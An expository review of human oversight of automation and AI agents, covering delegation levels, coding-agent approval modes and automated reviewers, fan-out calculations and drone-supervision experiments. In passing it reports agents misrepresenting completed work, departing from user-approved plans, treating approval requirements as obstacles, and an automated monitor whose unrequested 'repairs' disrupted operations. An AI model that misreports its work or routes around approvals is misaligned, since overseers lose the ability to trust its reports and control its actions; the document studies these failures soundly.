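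Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the four failures, and that its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the developers were reporting on a system they used themselves. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

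In 70% of the situations the researchers randomly generated, the best strategy transferred control more than once, but simpler strategies were sometimes better. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best just to hand the decision to whoever would make it best. When the harm grew quickly, the best strategy gave that person a brief chance to answer before the agent took over.

Mirsky and colleagues propose using similar strategies to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for information, seek permission or hand back control. The calculation would have to include whether the agent can reverse an action, what unexpected effects its tools might have, and whether a person is available. An agent that can run any command on a computer is much harder to model than Friday, which chose from a handful of actions whose downsides its designers could estimate.

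### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang classify agents by the role left to the user. They imagine repeatedly asking one agent, with the same model and tools each time, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it to. As a *collaborator*, she edits the agent's draft plan and divides the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis for herself, and she can take over the agent's part at any time. As a *consultant*, she comments on the plan and findings, but the agent does the work and she may be unable to take over.

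An *approver* sees the plan, but the agent does not wait for her comments. It contacts her to get past a login screen, to get a key for an analysis tool, or to confirm the report's format. If she has no key, it changes the analysis to avoid that tool. An *observer* receives a finished report. She can follow the agent's activity in a log, but her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

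These roles do not correspond exactly to Miller's seven degrees. Under his approval authority, the subordinate cannot carry out anything until the supervisor accepts a plan, while the agent consults Feng's approver only about obstacles and consequential actions, including any that she listed beforehand. In Miller's terms, that agent has full authority over most subtasks and approval authority over a few. The observer falls somewhere between inform and override, since she can stop the agent entirely but cannot correct it. The collaborator has no counterpart in Miller's list, because she and the agent hand work to each other.

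Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Their proposed test first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required score. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how much contact the designer requires.

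They also explain why a required approval may reduce risk less than it seems to. An agent that could earn money on its own except that a user must click "yes" once has similar risks to one that needs no click. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, nevertheless adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

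Users seem to want to delegate a lot of work but only limited authority. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision. They were more willing to automate communication and travel than mental or physical health. However, they were judging written scenarios, and people may feel differently about keeping the final decision when they have to make it many times a day.

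### Approval modes in coding agents

Users of coding agents face that many requests, and the products now offer several ways to avoid them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results. Claude Code's modes combine these forms in different proportions.

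In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, so the user approves the work in small steps. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts the plan. The user then chooses whether to approve each edit as well. A single approval can therefore cover one edit or an afternoon's work. The "bypass permissions" mode gives the agent nearly full authority, though any rules the user has written to deny specific actions still apply. The "dontAsk" mode blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

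Interactive sessions now usually start in auto mode. A second AI model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. The agent still asks the user first where she has written a rule that requires it. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace a person's review of sensitive operations.

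Codex's automated reviewer works similarly, but examines only actions that already require approval. It may approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

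A supervisor who uses automated review delegates the approval as well as the work, so she depends on two subordinates. The review is not strictly a check-in, because she hears nothing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research finding that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they cannot inspect.

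The change from management by consent to management by exception can be very quick. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command in manual mode, the user can approve it and switch to auto mode in the same answer, which eliminates most later requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move towards management by exception as they gain experience.

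### Control over what lasts

A person can also leave nearly all the work to agents and require approval only at a few points where the consequences become lasting. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe software that handled scheduling, payroll, help with note-taking and other jobs for a healthcare practice. The operator who built it had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the code herself, so she could not realistically check it line by line.

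She described a feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass automated tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. The new version then went to staging, a private copy of the system where she could try it. It reached the live system only with her explicit approval. The coding agents never had access to the live data.

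She also controlled what the agents carried from one session to the next. Each agent began a session by rereading a rulebook and the current task list. Agents could propose new lessons at the end of a session, but later sessions included only the lessons she approved. A new lesson deserves approval as much as a software release does, because a bad one could affect everything the agents write afterwards.

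Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared her account with six months of project records. They conclude that she exercised control mainly where the agents' work became lasting or could affect operations. In the terms of the twelve-site mission, the agents worked for long stretches between approvals, but each stretch ended before their work could do much harm.

Staging worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. It helped much less with properties she couldn't see, for which she relied on reports from other software. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nobody got a warning. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate.

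She responded to such problems by deliberately recreating known failures to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a respectable result for someone without formal training, but it does not establish that the platform was secure. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show whether her approvals led to fewer defects than another arrangement would have.

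The most serious failure came from a monitor that could act on its own findings. It misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. If the monitor had only been allowed to report problems, it would have sent the operator a false alarm instead.

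## Does more authority mean less work for the supervisor?

Miller's last requirement for delegation includes the prediction that the more authority the subordinate has, the more work the supervisor saves. Every task requires decisions, so each one the subordinate may make is one fewer for the supervisor. A supervisor who approves all twelve sites in the valley makes twelve decisions that she could have left to a drone with full authority.

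Miller also claims that delegation without any authority saves no work. This is nearly true by definition, since some authority is part of what he means by delegation. The claim also covers only the work of deciding. An assistant who books exactly the flight the boss dictates decides nothing, but still saves the boss from filling in the airline's forms.

The prediction that more authority saves the supervisor more work is the one worth testing, because it could be false. Miller recognises that it depends on the subordinate's competence. If a drone keeps choosing bad routes, the supervisor still has to choose the routes, but later and with the drone already in the wrong place.

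### The costs of delegating

Even a competent subordinate creates some work for the supervisor. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) acknowledge that she has to write instructions, monitor the automation and repair what goes wrong. The automation's behaviour also becomes less predictable to her.

Giving instructions takes little work when someone has prepared them in advance, as Playbook's designers did for the airfield attack. The commander who sets rules for a communications network has to think through the likely requests herself, which is worthwhile only if the rules will settle many of them.

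Giving the drone full authority can take the supervisor more time than it saves, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose she needs one minute to approve each of the twelve sites, or twelve minutes in all. If she gives the drone full authority instead, she might spend three minutes writing more careful instructions and half a minute per site glancing at the map. That totals nine minutes, so she saves three. But if the drone photographs one wrong building and she needs five minutes to sort it out, the total rises to fourteen minutes, which is longer than approving every site would have taken.

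Miller and Parasuraman describe a three-way trade-off between what the whole system of person and machine can do, how much work the supervisor has, and how unpredictable the automation is to her. Improving one of the three generally means giving up some of another. The valley mission can illustrate this with three supervisors:

- One specifies every turn for every drone. She gets all twelve sites and always knows where the drones will go, but she is busy throughout.
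- Another tells the drones to photograph the valley and leaves the rest to them. She also gets all twelve sites and does very little work, but she can't say where any drone will be in ten minutes.
- A third sends one drone along a fixed route that passes four of the sites. This is easy to set up and easy to predict, but she gets only a third of the photographs.

More authority moves a supervisor from the first arrangement towards the second. Her workload falls, but the drones become less predictable, which may add back some work if she has to keep checking what they are doing.

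Better design can ease the trade-off. A named play, for instance, is quick to call, and an operator who has practised it knows roughly what the drones will do. Miller and Parasuraman also favour letting the supervisor change the arrangement as conditions change, so that she can take back decisions when she has time for them. They claim that this flexibility improves awareness of the situation and overall performance, and makes mental workload "more balanced", which is a more modest and probably more realistic aim than reducing it.

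### How many machines one person can run

If giving machines more authority saves the supervisor work, one person should be able to supervise more of them. Researchers call the maximum number "fan-out" and estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, defines neglect time as how long a vehicle can be expected to keep performing acceptably without operator contact. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore the vehicle's performance to a good level or keep it there.

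The usual formula for how many drones one operator can run divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. Suppose a drone can work alone for 20 minutes (neglect time) and then needs the operator for 4 minutes (interaction time). While it works alone, she can attend to five others for 4 minutes each, so she can run six drones in total (20 / 4 + 1 = 6).

This assumes that she loses no time moving from one drone to the next. In practice, a drone waits while she notices that it needs her and works out what has happened to it. If this adds 4 minutes to every contact, each contact takes 8 minutes and the result falls to 20 / 8 + 1 = 3.5, which rounds down to three drones.

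Authority affects the calculation mainly through neglect time. If a drone has to ask for approval before each site, and each site takes five minutes, its neglect time cannot exceed five minutes, however capable it is. Without the approvals, it can work alone for as long as its ability allows. But a drone that has worked alone for a long time may take longer to deal with, because the operator has more to catch up on.

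| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting per contact | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time lost between drones | 20 min | 4 min | 0 | 6 |
| Waiting added | 20 min | 4 min | 4 min | 3.5 |
| More authority, contacts no longer than before | 40 min | 4 min | 4 min | 6 |
| More authority, longer contacts | 40 min | 12 min | 4 min | 3.5 |

In the last case, the drone works alone for twice as long, but each contact also takes the operator twice as long, so she can't run any more drones than before. More authority lets one person supervise more machines only if neglect time, the time a machine can run unattended, grows by a larger proportion than the time each contact takes. A supervisor who measures only neglect time will therefore overestimate the gain.

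Time lost switching between drones also matters more when contacts are short and frequent. Drones that need a one-minute approval every five minutes have a fan-out of 6 (5 / 1 + 1), as do drones that need four minutes of attention every 20 (20 / 4 + 1). If the operator loses a minute at each switch, fan-out falls to 3.5 with the short approvals and to 5 with the longer contacts.

Fan-out measures how many drones an operator can handle, not how much free time she has. An operator running six drones in the first row of the table has no spare time, because she is always attending to one of them. Delegating can greatly reduce the work per drone, but whether she has less to do overall depends on whether her employer gives her more drones. Employers often intend to, and Crandall and colleagues cite the need to run unmanned vehicles with fewer people as a reason for their research.

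### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the machines are alike and work independently, and that the operator deals with them one at a time. It also uses averages. Six drones that each need attention every 24 minutes fit into an operator's schedule only if they need it at different times. If three need it at once, two have to wait, as drones did in MIT's four-drone experiment.

Crandall and colleagues consider neglect time and interaction time useful but too crude to predict much of what vehicles do. They replace the two averages with four parts, each estimated from records of real operators:

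- how a vehicle's condition changes while the operator is working with it
- how its condition changes while she is not
- how long she takes to choose the next vehicle
- which vehicle she chooses, given the condition of all of them

A computer then simulates a whole mission by drawing at random from the recorded cases. The designer can change one part, such as how well the vehicles manage on their own, and see how the result changes. Crandall and colleagues tried the method on a simulated search-and-rescue mission and report that it described the observed teams accurately and could predict the effects of changing the interface or the vehicles' autonomy. However, their model still relies on some of the simpler formula's assumptions, namely that the vehicles are alike and independent.

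Crandall and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented log of one operator and three vehicles over 18 time steps. The operator works with a vehicle in 11 steps and spends the other seven choosing the next vehicle or just monitoring. They count these two activities together because they cannot tell from a log what she intended. This makes the effort of monitoring hard to measure, since a supervisor who gives no commands for ten minutes may be resting or watching anxiously.

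Fan-out's assumption that the robots work independently matters even more. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) uses a scheme by Lewis and colleagues that sorts robot teams by how the human's work grows with the number of robots. If one command moves a whole formation, the work is about the same for five robots as for fifty. If the robots work separately, the work grows in proportion to their number, and fan-out applies. If they have to coordinate closely and the human is responsible for the coordination, the work grows faster than their number. One reason is that the number of pairs of robots that might get in each other's way also grows faster. Two robots form one pair, four form six, and eight form 28.

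Plays can move a team into the easiest of these groups. Goodrich and colleagues report that researchers have used simple plays, such as grouping and searching, to manage simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots. More complicated plays, such as a coordinated rendezvous, had worked only with smaller teams.

Fan-out varies widely among real systems. Goodrich and colleagues cite a review by Cummings and colleagues in which the Predator drone needed three or more people per aircraft, while one person could manage ten or twelve Tomahawk missiles. The review found that fan-out jumped where the machines were autonomous enough for management by exception to replace management by consent. This fits Miller's prediction well, since the jump comes where the supervisor no longer has to approve each action. But drones and missiles do very different jobs, and a missile needs nobody to study hours of video, so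 the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to authority.

### The RoboFlag experiments

In the RoboFlag games of capture the flag, Parasuraman and colleagues compared different ways of delegating the same job to the same simulated robots.

In the first experiment, participants couldn't predict whether the opposing team would be offensive or defensive. They won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second experiment, participants performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints as they saw fit, but they also reported a slightly higher workload.

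That small increase conflicts with the expectation that delegation saves work. It probably arose because participants with two ways of instructing a robot had to choose between them and notice when to switch. In effect, they did a little more work and got better results for it.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether participants could assign a play to one robot or to several. Participants did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Perhaps participants with eight robots no longer had time to choose the best way of instructing each one. If so, flexibility is most useful to a supervisor who isn't already overloaded. The result is still discouraging, because a supervisor with eight robots needs the help more than one with four.

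Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the participants' tasks and ran it repeatedly with random variations. Its results closely matched the measured changes in workload from one interface to another. A designer may therefore be able to estimate how much workload flexibility adds before building an interface.

RoboFlag supports Miller's view that supervisors should be able to give instructions at different levels of detail. It is weaker evidence on authority, because the experiments varied the commands people could give, not how often the robots had to ask for approval. The benefit was mainly in performance, and none of the three results shows that participants had less to do.

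### Drones with and without a suitable play

Later work tested plays in more realistic drone missions. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of participants share up to five simulated drones, with each participant responsible for one of two neighbouring areas. They had to deal with high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages, in that order of priority.

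Each pair worked under three conditions: controlling everything manually, using tools that helped them choose and manage the drones' cameras, and calling plays that handled a series of flying and camera tasks, such as monitoring a road. With plays, the pairs were more accurate overall and earned their highest combined score, which weighted each job by its priority.

The twelve participants were all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone before. They might have learned the plays faster than most people, and the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. But the result agrees with the earlier studies that Fern and colleagues cite, which found that operators using plays performed better and had a more favourable workload than those using manual control or automation for single drones.

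Fern and colleagues also cite less encouraging work, in which operators who ran two to four drones alone had difficulty processing information from three or more sources and didn't use all their drones fully. Giving a drone more authority over its route doesn't reduce the amount of video that someone must watch.

A related claim is that, as automation and interfaces improve, switching between sources gradually becomes the main limit on how many one person can follow. The fan-out formula gives the same result. If a drone works alone for 20 minutes and the operator loses 4 minutes each time she switches to it, she cannot run more than six, even if the contact itself takes no time.

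Nobody can prepare a play for every situation. Suppose the operator has a play for photographing buildings along a road, but today's building is in a walled yard far from the road. She can call the play and correct it, or control the drone manually. Both are more work than calling a play that fits, and she has to notice the problem first.

Researchers working for the US Army ran three experiments on situations in which the operator had no play for what she needed, or only one that fit poorly. They were interested in how having good plays might leave operators worse prepared for such situations. An operator might stop watching closely because the plays usually work, or expect a play to be available and lose time looking for it. She might also get out of practice at manual control, or trust a play simply because the system offers it.

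If these effects are large, the workload saved on ordinary missions is partly offset by extra workload on unusual ones. Fern and colleagues cite favourable studies, but their summary does not show whether this happens, because it combines the benefits without separating missions with a suitable play from missions without one. A fair test would compare operators who have suddenly lost their plays with operators who never had any. The second group's workload would show how hard the mission is by itself, and any extra difficulty for the first group would be a result of having relied on plays.

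### An agent that made no mistakes

Bad routes and poorly fitting plays are failures of competence that better technology might remove. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) predicted that even when the machine is competent, giving it more autonomy would stop helping at some point, because the human would lose track of what it was doing.

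The experiment used a simple computer game to test this. A person and a software agent each controlled a figure that could move between nine rooms, pick up coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a required order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in their current room. The agent remembered perfectly where it had been and carried out every task efficiently. It reported only when it had finished a task.

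The 24 participants, students at Delft University of Technology, each played once under four conditions. The agent's autonomy increased from one condition to the next:

| Condition | What the person commanded | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each small action, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
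| 3 | Finding or delivering a block of a given colour | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal, with a single command | Which rooms to search, which colour to work on, and whether to search or deliver |

Miller's prediction about workload held. As the agent's autonomy increased, participants ranked it as less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. The pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance, with a test statistic of 34.2 when 7.8 would have been enough for statistical significance. The experiment is therefore evidence that autonomy reduces the human's burden, and it is a mistake to cite it for the opposite conclusion.

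But participants also found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and what it would do next, and this pattern was even more consistent, with a statistic of 49.7. In condition 4 the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each. The agent also blocked the doorway far more often than in the other conditions when the person wanted to enter a room. All ten blocks lost in the experiment were the person's mistakes, five of them in condition 4 and three in condition 1.

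The effect on speed is much less clear. Average completion time was shortest in condition 3 and longer in condition 4, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, while an error such as fetching a block twice might add 30. They add that 83% of participants had their fastest game in a condition other than the fourth. If all four conditions were equally good, about 75% would do so by chance, which is only two participants fewer.

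The experiment also suggests that idle time, a popular measure of efficiency, can be misleading. The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team didn't finish significantly faster. An agent can be busy without helping the team, for example when it fetches a block that its supervisor already has.

Participants preferred condition 3, and 63% thought the team had performed best in it, against 17% for condition 4. Some said they preferred it partly because the burden was low, although they had ranked condition 4 as less demanding. Johnson and colleagues suggest that burden may include more than the work of giving commands, and wondering where the agent has gone might be one example. Another participant liked condition 3 because it was automatic but they "still have control".

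### Designing for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues conclude that designers should pay attention to interdependence, the ways in which people and machines doing a shared job depend on one another. In the block game, the person's best choice of block depends on which one the agent is carrying. Under condition 3 she always knows, because she chose the colour. Under condition 4 she has handed over that decision, so she loses information she needs for her own work.

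Information can be lost in both directions. *RT4T*, a later paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues on the same experiment, points out that when the agent takes over the choice of room, it decides without information the person had when she was choosing. She may have just searched the nearest room and found nothing, but the agent doesn't know this and searches it again. Its decision is sensible given what it knows, so the kind of competence Miller requires would not have prevented the repeated search.

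Miller treats decisions as separate, so that each one a supervisor delegates removes its share of the work. This is roughly right if a drone photographs a valley while the operator does something unrelated. But if her next decision depends on the drone's, she has to ask or guess what it decided, which may take longer than making the decision herself.

Giving the agent less authority is one answer, but a smaller change would be to have it announce which colour it was fetching and which rooms it had found empty, without waiting for a reply. In Miller's terms, it would keep "inform" authority but report its decisions as they happened instead of only when it finished. The person would have a little more to read but fewer duplicate blocks to deal with. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left such messages out, so their experiment can't show how well condition 4 would have worked with them. They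 defend the choice by arguing that many real systems are just as opaque.

For that reason, the experiment is evidence against adding authority without adding communication, not against authority itself. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that, in joint work, people cannot get the benefits of higher autonomy without coordination. The evidence for this general claim is limited. It comes from one simple game with 24 students, and the clearest damage was to coordination and awareness, not to the time the job took.

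### Supervising several AI agents

A user of AI agents faces the same calculation as the drone operator, but she can misjudge neglect time more easily because she often can't tell that an agent has gone wrong until she checks its work. If an agent runs for two hours without stopping but misunderstands the request after ten minutes, its neglect time on that job is ten minutes.

Interaction time includes checking the result as well as answering the agent's questions. Checking may be quick if automated tests cover what matters, but an expert may need hours to verify a report on an open-ended research question. Suppose an agent works acceptably for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the user's time. By the formula, she could run 13 agents. If she needs 30 minutes to review each result properly, she can run only three. Letting the agents act without approval would remove some interruptions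 but would not shorten the 30-minute reviews.

The number of required approvals is a poor measure of how much supervising a person does. The experienced Claude Code users in *From Delegation to Action Approval* let the program make many decisions without asking them, but they were evidently still watching, because they interrupted their agents more often than other users did. The usage data includes approvals and interruptions but not time, so it doesn't show whether these users spent less time supervising overall.

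Several agents working on one program are also likely to affect each other's work. If one changes a function while another is writing code that relies on it, the program may fail even if each does its own job well. The user then has to find the conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. She can avoid some conflicts by giving the agents separate parts of the program. Where the parts overlap, having each agent announce what it is about to change may save her more work than letting it run for another hour.

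## What check-ins catch and what they miss

A check-in catches an error only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, and answers in time. If she clicks "yes" on a coding agent's request without reading it, or if a veto period runs out while she is looking at another screen, the action goes ahead unchecked.

The four-drone experiment at MIT is useful here because it measured some of these failures separately.

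### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 20 to 42, ten of them men. Nine were Air Force officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had worked with drones beyond ordinary remote-controlled planes. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant ran two half-hour missions. The quiet mission had seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a drone failure, and the busy one had 13.

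The drones began each mission with a workable plan for destroying 19 targets. They could fire at each target only during a 20-second window. Three participants used each of four kinds of support:

| Support | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Drew the timeline, marked busy periods ahead and suggested targets to postpone | The operator |
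| Super active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired on schedule | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

The super active version used management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired, a box appeared beside its timeline showing the target, the action and a countdown, and the operator could cancel the action.

Operators using this version had the highest scores, and their drones spent the least time waiting for attention. But the lead in score was statistically significant only over the active version, and only in the busy missions. In the quiet missions, the kind of support made no significant difference to the score.

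The most serious errors involved targets that headquarters had taken off the list during the mission. A red message in a chat window announced each change, with a sound. Operators nevertheless destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in busy missions. There were nominally three opportunities for this error in each busy mission and two in each quiet one, so operators made it in about 19% of cases when busy and 4% when not. (The true number of opportunities varied, because a drone first had to reach the target.)

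Operators who fired manually made the most strikes on friendly targets. Mitchell and colleagues say in their summary that management by exception led to more of these errors, but this is true only in comparison with the passive and active versions. The differences between the four versions were also far from statistically significant (p = 0.878, where the usual threshold is 0.05). With eight errors among four groups of three people, one careless participant could have changed the order.

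The experiment therefore shows that a 30-second veto lets some serious errors through, but it doesn't show that a veto is more dangerous than manual firing. Operators with the veto correctly cancelled an action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of those. The other eight times, they read the message and removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps.

### Noticing that something is wrong

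Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones that needed attention had to wait, and sorted the waiting by its cause:

| Why the drone waited | Average per mission | Share in quiet missions | Share in busy missions | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was dealing with it | 82 seconds | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
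| The operator had not realised | 264 seconds | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

Most of the drones' waiting happened because nobody had noticed the problem. One operator left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following the plan. Greater autonomy can shorten the queue by reducing the time operators spend dealing with drones, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that it can eliminate the waiting caused by unnoticed problems.

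The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers attributed waiting to lack of awareness whenever it fit neither of the other two categories, so an operator who had knowingly given up on a drone could count as unaware of it. The correlation with the score is also partly automatic, because a missed target both added waiting time and lowered the score. Even so, unnoticed waiting would have to fall by more than two-thirds to be shorter than the time operators spent dealing with drones.

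Researchers offer several explanations for why people miss automation's errors. Suppose a drone is about to fire on a target that headquarters has just taken off the list.

- The operator may have lost situation awareness, meaning that she no longer knows what is happening, what it means or what is likely to happen next. She missed the message, so the countdown looks normal to her.
- She may be complacent. She would recognise the mistake if she compared the countdown with the message, but the computer usually gets this right and she has stopped checking.
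- She may have automation bias, which is a tendency not to look for evidence against the computer's answer, or to disregard it. She has read the message and seen the countdown, but assumes the computer must have a reason to fire.

A louder alert might help the first operator but would do little for the third, who already has the information.

The explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. The super active operators were rated highest for understanding the current situation, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency and suggest that automation bias may also have contributed. Operators readily changed the drones' routes, perhaps because they saw this as their own job, but were reluctant to interfere with firing, which they saw as the computer's job.

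The awareness ratings are uncertain. The researchers also quizzed operators during the missions, but dropped the quiz because the answers disagreed with the observers' ratings. Yet *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article by Cummings and Mitchell on the same experiment, reports the same statistical results as coming from the quiz. With eight errors and a disputed measure of awareness, we can't tell which mechanism was at work.

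Watching for a reason to use a veto also takes effort. Across both missions, the super active operators answered questions from their commanders about as slowly as the operators who did everything manually, which suggests they had no more spare attention than the manual operators. Mitchell and colleagues think the super active operators had to work harder mentally to keep up with actions they were no longer carrying out.

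### Understanding the proposal

Automated plans are sometimes easier to read than to judge. In a 2004 study by Roth and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, operators could follow the plans a computer made for a group of drones but could not see the reasons behind them, so they couldn't tell whether a plan was good or what would happen if they changed it. An operator who approves or refuses a plan in that position is mostly guessing.

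Users of AI systems have similar trouble. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues take this as a reason to require confirmation before irreversible actions. But it also gives reason to doubt that confirmation will help, since a user who can't see the flaw will probably approve the action.

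A check-in may also give the supervisor false information. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 reported failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In 679 of these failures, or about 10%, the agent had misrepresented what it did. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. A supervisor who reads only the agent's report cannot notice such an error.

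In another 763 cases, or about 12%, the agent departed from what the user expected, and sometimes from a plan the user had approved. Reviewing a plan carefully doesn't help much if the agent doesn't follow it. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and people are more likely to post about an agent that infuriated them than about one that worked.

### Answering in time

A correct answer is useless if it comes after the action. According to Mitchell and colleagues, when a Predator drone ran into icing over Bosnia in 1999, the extra workload delayed the crew's response too long, and the drone had an accident. In the MIT experiment, manual operators usually had little time between an order to spare a target and the moment they were due to fire on it.

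When operators became overloaded, some concentrated on fewer drones while others tried to keep up with all four. In two examples Cummings and Mitchell describe, an operator who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets, while one who tried to manage all four missed six and sent a drone through a threat area. These are only two people, but their results suggest that a supervisor with too many requests may do better to answer some properly and leave the rest.

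This is riskier under management by exception, where the drones fire if she doesn't answer.

Giving people less time can also cause problems even when they meet the deadline. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Ruff and colleagues varied how long participants supervising four simulated drones had to override the computer. Shorter limits increased workload and worsened performance.

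### Consent against exception

The MIT experiment did not directly compare consent with exception. Mitchell and colleagues left out the version in which the computer proposes an action and waits for approval, because they considered it too similar to the active and super active versions.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with participants supervising one, two or four simulated drones. Mitchell and colleagues report that management by consent produced better performance and awareness than the other two, although participants did not always rate its workload as lower. With manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones increased.

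The advantage of consent did not reappear in 2004, when Ruff and colleagues compared the two arrangements with two and four drones and found no significant difference in performance or workload. When the computer announced an action under management by exception, participants tended to carry it out themselves instead of waiting for the computer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants may not have trusted the recommendations or may not have evaluated them properly.

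This makes the result hard to interpret. The participants had turned a veto period into something closer to management by consent, with the extra work of carrying out each action. A designer who chooses management by exception to reduce the supervisor's workload may not succeed if the supervisor acts on every notice.

Cummings and Mitchell note that the active version of their system, which they treat as the closest to consent, performed worst, contrary to the 2002 result. This is weak evidence against consent, because the active version mainly suggested postponing targets instead of preparing each shot and asking for permission.

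They also conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, as in releasing weapons, but may suit reconnaissance. This is sensible, though their error counts don't establish it. Operators often ran the Patriot missile system in a mode similar to management by exception, and during the war in Iraq it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. These accidents show how serious a missed veto can be, but not whether requiring approval would have prevented them.

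### Do laboratory results apply to real work?

Researchers commonly expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to make people less aware of the situation and slower to take over when the automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by Onnasch and colleagues, broadly supported the idea that the degree of automation predicts these effects.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that this may hold for simple laboratory tasks, but object to applying it to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. They looked at these four separately and added an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator.

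The table below gives the reported correlations between the amount of automation and two outcomes. A value of 1 means the outcome improved consistently as automation increased, −1 means it worsened consistently, and 0 means there was no significant trend.

| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a drone task outside their expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
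| Participants in the MIT experiment | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No figure |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | 1 |

The results don't follow the expected pattern. Routine performance improved consistently in only one experiment, and awareness did not fall in any of the four with a figure for it. Among the nuclear operators, it rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers of complex systems should not rely on predictions based on levels of automation, and doubt that finer levels would improve them.

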